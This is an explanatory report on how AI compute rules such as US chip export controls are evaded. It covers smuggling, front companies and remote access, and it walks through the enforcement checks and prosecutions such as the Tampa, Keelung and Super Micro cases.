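# How AI compute rules can be evaded, and which enforcement mechanisms can detect it

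## What do AI compute rules require, and what must an enforcer find out?

AI compute rules restrict who may own or use the specialised chips that run large AI systems, or what those chips may compute. The best known are US export controls, which since October 2022 have required a licence to send the most capable chips to China and some other countries. Researchers have also drafted international agreements that would directly limit the training of new AI models in every country that signs. A company can evade such rules by smuggling chips, renting them under another firm's name, or reporting one kind of computation while running another. To catch evasion, an enforcer needs different facts about the chips depending on the rule.

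### Why regulators start with chips

An AI accelerator is a chip designed or mainly sold for training and running AI models. Analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. Training uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, and an accelerator can do huge numbers of these at once.

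The size of a training run is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Three of the proposed agreements would impose a ban or a licence requirement at 10^25 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak with 16-bit numbers. If it sustains 40% of that in practice, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take one H100 almost 800 years, and 3,000 of them a little over three months.

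Those 3,000 chips must work together. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so its parts sit on many chips that pass intermediate results to each other. Chips that process different portions of the data must also keep combining their results so that every copy of the model stays the same. The chips therefore need fast network links, and housing them together requires large buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. The biggest clusters have outgrown even these buildings. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) described plans by Google, Cisco and Marvell for networks that join data centres in different regions.

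This bulk is a large part of why chips are attractive to regulate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares chips with the other ingredients of a large AI project. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for it would intrude on the rest of the economy, and algorithms and stored data take up too little physical space to track. AI chips are easier to track because they have few other uses and take up a lot of space in large numbers.

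Advanced AI chips also depend on a small number of producers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step for frontier accelerators, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory those accelerators use. This concentration makes the chips easier to trace. The paper cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them.

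However, China is building its own chip supply chain. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had completed a one-gigawatt site using only domestically made chips and had switched part of it on. Nvidia's sales records would not include those chips, so an agreement covering them would also need records from Chinese manufacturers.

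### Ownership, remote access and use

Ownership rules determine who may have the chips, and they are in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, introduced its chip controls in a rule of 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The controls apply to companies as well as to territory. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Supplying a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country therefore also requires a licence.

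Remote-access rules govern who may use chips that someone else owns. The United States had no such rules until recently. BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that the export regulations did not cover selling computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company barred from buying a cluster of H100s could therefore still legally rent one abroad.

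In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that opening with a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide large volumes of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or D:5 countries. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and gives chip factories fewer ways to rebut a presumption that the advanced chips they make fall under the controls. BIS said the rule was meant to bring remote access further into line with the existing controls on physical shipment (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

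The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final rule", which is binding immediately while the agency still takes public comments. It also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had never enforced.

The text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older documents use "artificial intelligence", so the "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are advanced AI chips. The wording follows a September 2026 executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still write "AI".

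Use limits restrict what a large cluster may compute, whoever owns it. International agreements on these limits are only proposals so far. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight texts on how to enforce such agreements, and four name a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a rule applies. Aaron Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anthony Aguirre would set the prohibition at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25. The two prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, and the lower one would require an enforcer to cover far more companies and far smaller buildings.

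Other proposed limits concern the content of the computing work more than its size. Baker and colleagues' examples include compulsory safety tests for the largest models and restrictions on models specialised for military purposes. Some US rules already depend on how chips are used. The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so a data centre operator that relies on the exemption is making a claim about what its chips are running.

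### How the rules measure a cluster

Total FLOP measures the amount of computation used for a piece of work. An inspector can learn how fast a cluster could compute by counting its chips, but needs a record of its activity over time to learn how much it has computed. For this reason, some thresholds refer to speed, in FLOP per second.

A limit in FLOP per second is ambiguous unless it specifies the number format, because accelerators run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

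US export rules deal with this through total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

For the H100 this gives about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same.

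BIS uses the measure at two scales. For single chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review of exports to China for chips below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. For whole sites, the remote-access control applies above 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Dividing by the H100's figure turns that into a number of chips:

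12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes fewer fast chips to reach the limit, about 570 at 21,000 TPP each. The count can also include chips in several buildings. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

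On the same assumption as before, 760 H100s would need a little over a year to complete 10^25 FLOP, and between five and six weeks for 10^24. The American limit is well below what Baker and colleagues mean by "large-scale" computing, which is thousands of high-end chips running for several months. But it is looser than the draft agreement of Scher and colleagues, under which monitoring would begin at 16 H100s. TPP also counts only peak arithmetic, leaving out the memory speed and network links that determine how much of the peak a training run can use.

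### Five facts an enforcer may need

A licensing officer enforcing an ownership rule needs to know where a chip is and who owns it. The owner's name on an invoice is not enough, because the rule also depends on the owner's ultimate parent company. Enforcing a remote-access rule also requires knowing who is using the chip, since the tenant of a reputable data centre may not be trustworthy. To enforce a use limit, an authority must find out what the chip is running and whether there are undeclared chips, which could be used to evade a limit on training.

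Questions about location, owner, user and workload concern chips that the enforcer already knows of. Checking those chips cannot show whether there are undeclared ones, because that question concerns the entire stock. Baker and colleagues base their account of verification on this distinction. They assume that organisations must declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. The verifier, which could be a government or an international body, must then confirm that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, which together would mean that every large-scale use complies.

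Each of these tasks has two parts. A declaration may be false, or it may truthfully describe something the rules forbid, as when a company reports a model and hopes nobody notices that it lacked a required approval. Undeclared computing may take place on a cluster unknown to the authority, or in a declared facility, meaning a data centre that its owner has reported, but without some of its work. An enforcer has to search a country for an unknown cluster, but already knows where a declared facility is and has to account for its chips' time. Small violations of either kind could also go unnoticed and add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each check below the threshold of the rule itself.

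Koopmanschap and Barten also distinguish old chips from new ones. If every new accelerator goes from the factory into a monitored facility, enforcers need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Otherwise, they must keep searching for as long as new chips escape monitoring.

Export controls fit this scheme loosely, because they rely mainly on licences and sales records. The closest thing to a declaration is often the end user and address that an exporter states in the paperwork. But an enforcer must still establish much the same facts, and each of the main ways of evading the rules hides one of them.

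| Evasion route | Kind of rule it defeats | Fact it mainly hides |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips, or diverting them after a lawful export | Ownership | Where the chip is |
| Ordering chips from a factory through a front company | Ownership | Who owns the chip |
| Renting chips in the cloud under a disguised identity | Remote access | Who is using the chip |
| Running forbidden work in a declared facility | Use | What the chip is running |
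| Presenting training as inference | Use | What the chip is running |
| Operating an undeclared site | Use | Whether undeclared chips exist |
| Building a cluster from weaker GPUs | Ownership and use | Whether undeclared chips exist |

Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to an unauthorised user or place. It often hides more than the chip's location, because the chip usually gets a new owner and may end up at an undeclared site. Weaker GPUs also pose a difficulty for enforcers, because these chips are never counted. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the family of chips from which most accelerators descend, and many models sold for gaming or office work fall below the limits in the rules. A company might buy thousands of them without breaking any law.

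### The families of mechanism

Supply-chain checks track chips using the records of the firms that make, sell and ship them. They include the questions a chip factory asks new customers and the screening an exporter does before a sale.

An end-use check is a site inspection in which government officials confirm that the stated user has the exported goods and is using them as the paperwork described. Under an international agreement, inspectors might work at a site permanently or visit on demand when another party raises a suspicion.

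Remote site monitoring means observing data centres from outside. Analysts check satellite and aerial images for cooling equipment, or electricity records for the heavy, steady load of a large cluster.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require cloud providers to establish who their customers are and who owns or controls those customers. Banks have long had similar duties.

Off-chip monitoring devices are verification equipment installed in a data centre outside the AI chips. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors, which record quantities such as power use. An analyst can use these measurements to attempt workload classification, which means inferring what kind of computation the chips are doing. An inspector can also rerun part of a declared computation on trusted machines and compare the results.

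On-chip mechanisms are functions in a chip's hardware or firmware (the basic software that controls it) that report or limit where or how the chip is used. Many depend on attestation, in which the chip signs a message with a secret key to prove its identity or state remotely. One use of attestation is location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signed request, and the response time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Other designs would slow the chip's links to neighbouring chips, or stop it from working unless it periodically received a new licence.

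People can also be a source of information. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work as three separate layers of verification. Each could in principle provide information about all five facts.

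## How are controlled chips smuggled or diverted, and what do trade checks catch?

A controlled chip changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it, TSMC fabricates it, and a server builder such as Super Micro or Hewlett Packard Enterprise mounts it in a server, usually with seven others. A distributor sells the server to a buyer, who may run it, rent it out or resell it. At each step someone records who is receiving the chips and where they are going, and most trade checks are reviews of those records. A smuggler therefore needs someone in the chain to falsify a record, or to divert the chips after recording them accurately.

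Three prosecutions illustrate how controlled chips are smuggled. In November 2025, US prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four men with sending Nvidia chips to China through a front company called Janford Realtor. The next month, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation into a much larger trade in H100s and H200s. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people over servers containing Nvidia's newer B300. One Houston defendant and his company have pleaded guilty. The Tampa and Keelung accounts come from indictments, so they are allegations that were unproven when filed.

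### Where each scheme broke the chain

The Tampa defendants allegedly used US companies to disguise buyers in China. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that two of them owned Janford Realtor, which never took part in a property deal. With a third defendant, they found customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and another US company. The fourth owned an Alabama distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, and allegedly supplied the chips. On paper, these were sales between American firms, which need no export licence. A careful distributor might have questioned an estate agency's order for data-centre processors, but prosecutors say this distributor's owner was part of the scheme.

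To get the chips out of the country, the group allegedly listed Malaysia and Thailand as the destination on its shipping documents, according to Tampa Free Press' *Fake Florida Realty Firm At Center Of $4 Million AI Chip Smuggling Ring*. Two shipments carrying 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 H200s. The older A100 has about a third of the H100's speed, so the 400 that got through equal roughly 125 H100s in computing capacity. If each supercomputer held eight H100s, the stopped shipments had about as much capacity as the successful ones.

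In Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors say that Alan Hao Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide both what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. According to the plea agreement, as reported by CyberScoop, Hao Global sold the chips to Chinese businesses.

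The false brand name for which the case is best known comes from a complaint against a different man, the owner of a New York technology company, and was only an allegation when prosecutors announced it. His associates allegedly obtained chips through straw purchasers, who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that does not exist. The export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. Prosecutors also accuse the head of a Virginia IT company of helping to recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm, and of agreeing to tell the inspectors not to mention China.

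The Keelung defendants had to get past stricter checks. A buyer of B300 servers must be on Nvidia's whitelist, must document the end user and end use for both Nvidia and Super Micro, and may not resell the servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). For an order of more than eight servers, staff from both companies must also inspect the site. Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server seller, was on the whitelist and ordered 130 servers, supposedly to install in space rented from the data-centre operator Chief Telecom.

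Chief Telecom did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 servers. One B300 server can draw around 14 kilowatts, so the full order would have needed nearly two megawatts, and a competent site visit should have exposed the problem. Prosecutors say the defendants concealed the shortage, and that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office got the order approved by claiming the verification was complete. The other accused include two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, the chief executive of one of its distributors, a project manager at Chief Telecom and the head of a customs clearance firm. If the allegations are true, almost every company that should have checked the order had an employee helping it through.

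ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Some defendants had set up a company in Japan to receive servers, and some allegedly created fake websites. The remaining 56 servers were also bound for a company in Japan, but Taiwanese customs officials noticed irregularities and stopped them, the Taipei Times (2026) reported.

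Flying Tiger's head, who was still at large in August, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the resale, or about $286,000 per server. The charges are breach of trust and forgery, and prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for four of the nine defendants. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of two former employees.

### Why valid papers do not rule out a resale

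Export papers record what the parties said at the time of the sale, and the buyer can change plans later even if every word was true. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists five US prosecutions of people accused of trying to move Nvidia equipment to China. In the Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States with labels for Malaysia or Singapore and papers that appeared valid, because neither destination then required a licence. An officer checking those papers against the rules would have had no reason to hold the goods.

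US law does forbid the later resale, since the controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. But by then the seller has usually received its money, and the resale may be between two foreign firms that file nothing in the United States. Servers are also easy to forward before anyone installs them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that customers often kept computers in boxes for weeks or months, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

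The rules can also change between shipments. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes. Since BIS began reviewing such sales case by case, an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer proof of smuggling. An investigator also has to establish when the chip was exported and whether its sale was licensed.

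### What each check can observe

The main trade checks take place at different moments and give the people doing them different information.

| Check | When it takes place | What the checker learns | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Before shipment, where the rules require one | The stated buyer, its parent company and the intended use | Sales that need no licence, and later resale |
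| Seller's due diligence | Before the sale | End-user documents, and sometimes the intended site | Front companies and dishonest staff |
| Customs papers | At the border | The declared goods, their value and the next destination | False descriptions, unless someone opens the box |
| Payment records | During and after the sale | Who paid whom | What the payment was for |
| Serial-number registry | When an owner reports a sale or someone reads a number | The last recorded owner and address | Any transfer that nobody reports |
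| Paid informants | At any time | What insiders know, including intentions | Schemes whose members all stay silent |

Sellers are well placed to catch a front company because they deal with it directly. Arnold & Porter advises them to identify the end user even when the customer is American, and to consider asking for end-use certificates. That advice fits the Tampa and Houston cases, where much of the buying took place inside the United States. But prosecutors in Keelung say the defendants there supplied false end-user documents. A certificate adds little unless someone with no stake in the sale, which usually rules out sales staff, checks it against the building where the chips are supposed to be.

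Customs officers caught the last Keelung shipment, so border checks can work even after the seller's checks have failed. But 74 servers had already left by then, and the batch the officers stopped was one of the larger ones. Officers cannot open every box, and if the allegations about the SANDKYAN labels are true, an officer who opened one of these would have had to recognise the hardware without its maker's name.

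Investigators can also compare two countries' customs totals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calls the difference consistent with $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. If an H100 and its share of the server cost $35,000, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 90,000 H100s. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, for example when one records where goods originated and the other where they went next. Investigators can use a gap this large to decide which route to examine, but not to identify individual shipments.

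Payment records are often better evidence than shipping papers, because a smuggler has to collect the money from somewhere. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. A bank would have seen those transfers, but it had no reason to know that the American company was shipping controlled chips. Prosecutors could connect the transfers to the shipments once they were investigating. Smugglers can also falsify financial records. In a case related to the Keelung indictment, the head of an electronics company allegedly issued four false invoices to hide where the proceeds went.

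A registry would link each chip's serial number to an owner and an address, and would require both buyer and seller to report a sale. It would help most after a seizure, when the authorities could look up the last registered owner and ask how the chip left their possession. It would not have prevented the Keelung resale by itself, because Flying Tiger could have registered all 130 servers at Chief Telecom and never updated the entries. Someone would still have to visit and read the serial numbers, and even those may be false. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a broker and others swapped serial-number stickers the day before a US government inspection. Attestation by the chip itself would be harder to fake than a sticker.

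Informants can report a false end user before the chips move, which none of the paperwork would reveal. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a US bill, would pay them to do so. Anyone whose original information led to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Fines would fund the programme, which is modelled on the one at the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026, but the House has not yet voted.

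Large schemes employ many people who could report them. Relabelling chips takes warehouse workers, and the Keelung scheme allegedly involved staff at half a dozen firms. But an informant's reward depends on BIS collecting a fine. Informants could become rich by exposing a large American supplier but may get nothing if the culprit is a foreign shell company with no money. People therefore have the least incentive to report the small intermediaries that appear in most of these cases.

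### How many chips get through

Court cases cover only the schemes that somebody noticed. Two research groups have estimated the total, and both give very wide ranges.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the earlier estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China ...* (2025) says that they used open-source evidence and a probabilistic model, giving each uncertain quantity a range of values and combining the ranges. They estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 30 percent of the inference capacity China acquired that year.

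Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same stock, but the largest deals may never appear on a public website.

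*Diversion and resale*, a newer estimate that Epoch AI published in April 2026, covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025. It counts H100-equivalents, so its figures are not directly comparable with the number of chips for 2024. With 90% confidence, Epoch AI puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting alone provide evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents, which is about the bottom of that range. Epoch AI thinks the true figure is probably higher because so much smuggling goes undetected.

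How much this matters depends on how many chips China obtained in other ways. The documented 300,000 equal about a quarter of the capacity that China acquired legally or made at home, which implies that those sources supplied around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The median estimate would then make smuggled chips about a third of China's total:

660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35%

The same calculation gives about 19% at the bottom of the range and 57% at the top. Even the low figure is substantial, but the range is too wide to tell whether smuggling is a useful supplement for Chinese developers or their main source of computing.

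The Tampa, Houston and Keelung prosecutions together account for roughly 7,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate, even including Hsu's attempted exports. Most of the documented diversion must therefore come from other cases and from journalists' reports. The 7,000 figure assumes that Hsu's chips cost $30,000 each, that each Keelung server held eight B300s, and that one B300 equals a little over two H100s.

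Some of those reports describe large operations. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who testified to the House science committee, said there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had described big H100 smuggling operations by early 2024. In mid-2024, journalists at *The Information* interviewed people from eight separate smuggling networks. Warner's office also cites reports of at least eight networks, each with transactions above $100 million. Opportunities for smuggling have also grown with the market. CNAS (2023) predicted in October 2023 that the world's stock of controlled chips would rise quickly and that diversion would become easier as it did.

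### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

For years Nvidia disputed that its chips were being smuggled or diverted to China. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, used to say he was certain that nobody was doing so, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). In March 2026, days after the Justice Department charged three men connected with Super Micro, two senators asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks had misled officials who were deciding on Nvidia's licences for China (Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026)).

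At the December hearing, Huang changed position and told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the company's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules and had never knowingly diverted anything. He said the smuggling happened further along the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer".

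Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later tried to check what it had shipped, but "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia put Megaspeed on a no-sell list in June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is still investigating. Huang also admitted he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

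Even if Nvidia obeyed the rules, as Huang claims, the checks are no more reassuring, because a seller can complete every required step and still lose track of its chips after one or two resales. The Megaspeed episode also shows how little a private company can do when it suspects a customer. Nvidia could ask to see the boxes and refuse further sales, but it had no power to search a customer's premises or take back chips the customer had paid for.

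### The licence requirement for five countries

The November 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule moves one check earlier on the routes smugglers are thought to use most. It requires a licence for exports and re-exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within those countries, because BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and the Commerce Department has said it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions or further licence requirements.

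There is evidence for four of the five countries in these cases, none of which involved Brazil. The Tampa group allegedly named Malaysia and Thailand on its papers, the Los Angeles shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and most of the Keelung servers that reached China went through Indonesia. In the Los Angeles case, a licence requirement would have given BIS a chance to examine the buyer before the chips left.

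The rule exempts chips going to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States, provided that they meet reporting requirements. American cloud companies therefore don't need a licence for every server they install in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS also has more power over a company based in the United States, where prosecutors can seize its records and arrest its managers. But Janford Realtor and Hao Global were both American companies. A front company in Florida costs little to set up, so the risk of evasion depends largely on whether BIS checks the reports it receives.

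Smugglers could also route chips through countries that are not on the list, such as Japan, where the last two Keelung shipments were headed. BIS can add a new transit country only after noticing that smugglers have started to use it. Honest buyers in the five listed countries face paperwork and delays that their American competitors there avoid, which may make Chinese chips more attractive to them. These buyers could not object in advance because the Commerce Department issued the rule without prior notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The comment period runs until mid-January 2027.

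For orders that do need a licence, BIS officers will have to judge whether the stated buyer is the real one. They will start with end-user documents, the kind Flying Tiger allegedly falsified. They will also have to decide before shipment, when they cannot know where the servers will be a year later.

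## Can a site inspection show that exported chips are still there?

The most direct way to learn whether a buyer still has its servers is to go and count them, which BIS does through end-use checks. A check can expose a missing shipment, but a buyer who knows an officer is coming can set up fake servers. US prosecutors say a group connected with the server maker Super Micro did this in 2025, filling warehouses with imitations after the real servers had gone to China.

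### How an end-use check works

BIS makes most of its checks after goods ship, but it makes a few beforehand to see whether the buyer is genuine. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers the controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. Export compliance specialists search shipping, licensing and intelligence records for risky exports and choose which ones to check. An export control officer then visits the site, or BIS sends a special agent or a "sentinel team".

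The buyer usually knows in advance that an inspection is coming. A specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the visiting officer arranges a date through the US embassy and the host government. American officers have no right to enter premises in another country, so they need the host government's consent as well as the company's cooperation.

At the site, the officer has to find the goods, count them and judge how the owner is using them. Servers of the same model look alike, so to match them to a sale, the officer must compare each machine's serial number with the exporter's records. The officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor makes the final decision. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused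 access or the officer could not find it. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 80% favorable, 6% unfavorable and 14% unverified.

BIS staff are supposed to put a company on a watch list after either an unfavorable or an unverified rating. They are also supposed to open an investigative lead if the rating is unfavorable, or nominate the company for the Unverified List, which names foreign firms that BIS has been unable to check, if it is unverified. Refusing a visit can therefore get a company listed, but one that has already resold its servers may prefer that to letting an officer discover they are gone.

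### How many checks BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. Export control officers at embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of the checks.

*New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* counted only 11 of these officers in nine locations abroad, though the number may have grown since. With 11 officers, each would have had to complete almost 150 checks in fiscal 2025, or nearly three a week, on top of travel and paperwork. BIS asked Congress for 18 officers in its 2026 budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Its 2027 request includes 40 more abroad and would raise the agency's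 funding from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

Export rules do not make owners register their data centres, so there is no official number of sites to set beside the 1,840 checks. The closest comparison is with the number of exports. A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), gives the figures for China and Hong Kong:

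| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks selected | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

These figures cover every kind of export, most of which need no inspection, and leave out the countries smugglers route chips through. AI servers are easier to cover than exports in general because buyers keep many of them in one place. The Super Micro audit described below supposedly counted 2,107 servers in three warehouses, which would be about 17,000 chips at eight per server. A hundred audits of that size would cover 1.7 million chips, so BIS could check a meaningful share of exported AI chips if it chose its targets well.

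Two audits, one on Russia and one on China, found problems in how the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) selects and completes its checks. Most of the specialists interviewed for the Russia audit either did not know about the agency's targeting guidelines or did not use them. One looked for transactions 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. The China audit found that 23 of the 642 checks BIS approved over five years never took place. Another 76 stayed open past their deadlines, half of them for more than a year. As a result, after 13 checks with bad results, staff did not put the Chinese parties on the watch list until the auditors pointed this out. The case-management system cannot flag overdue checks, and BIS managers learned of the backlog from the audit.

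BIS accepted the recommendations of the China audit but rejected the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its work. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General replied that these checks are the main way BIS confirms that nobody has diverted an export.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert Super Micro servers to China. BIS calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Much of what follows is an allegation from the indictment.

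Liaw and Chang allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Many of the servers went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China this way between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. Liaw had texted a Company-1 executive, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", the date when new export restrictions were due.

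As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits, while Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, according to the summary of the indictment in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases to make it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. He allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff for an audit in late 2024, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*.

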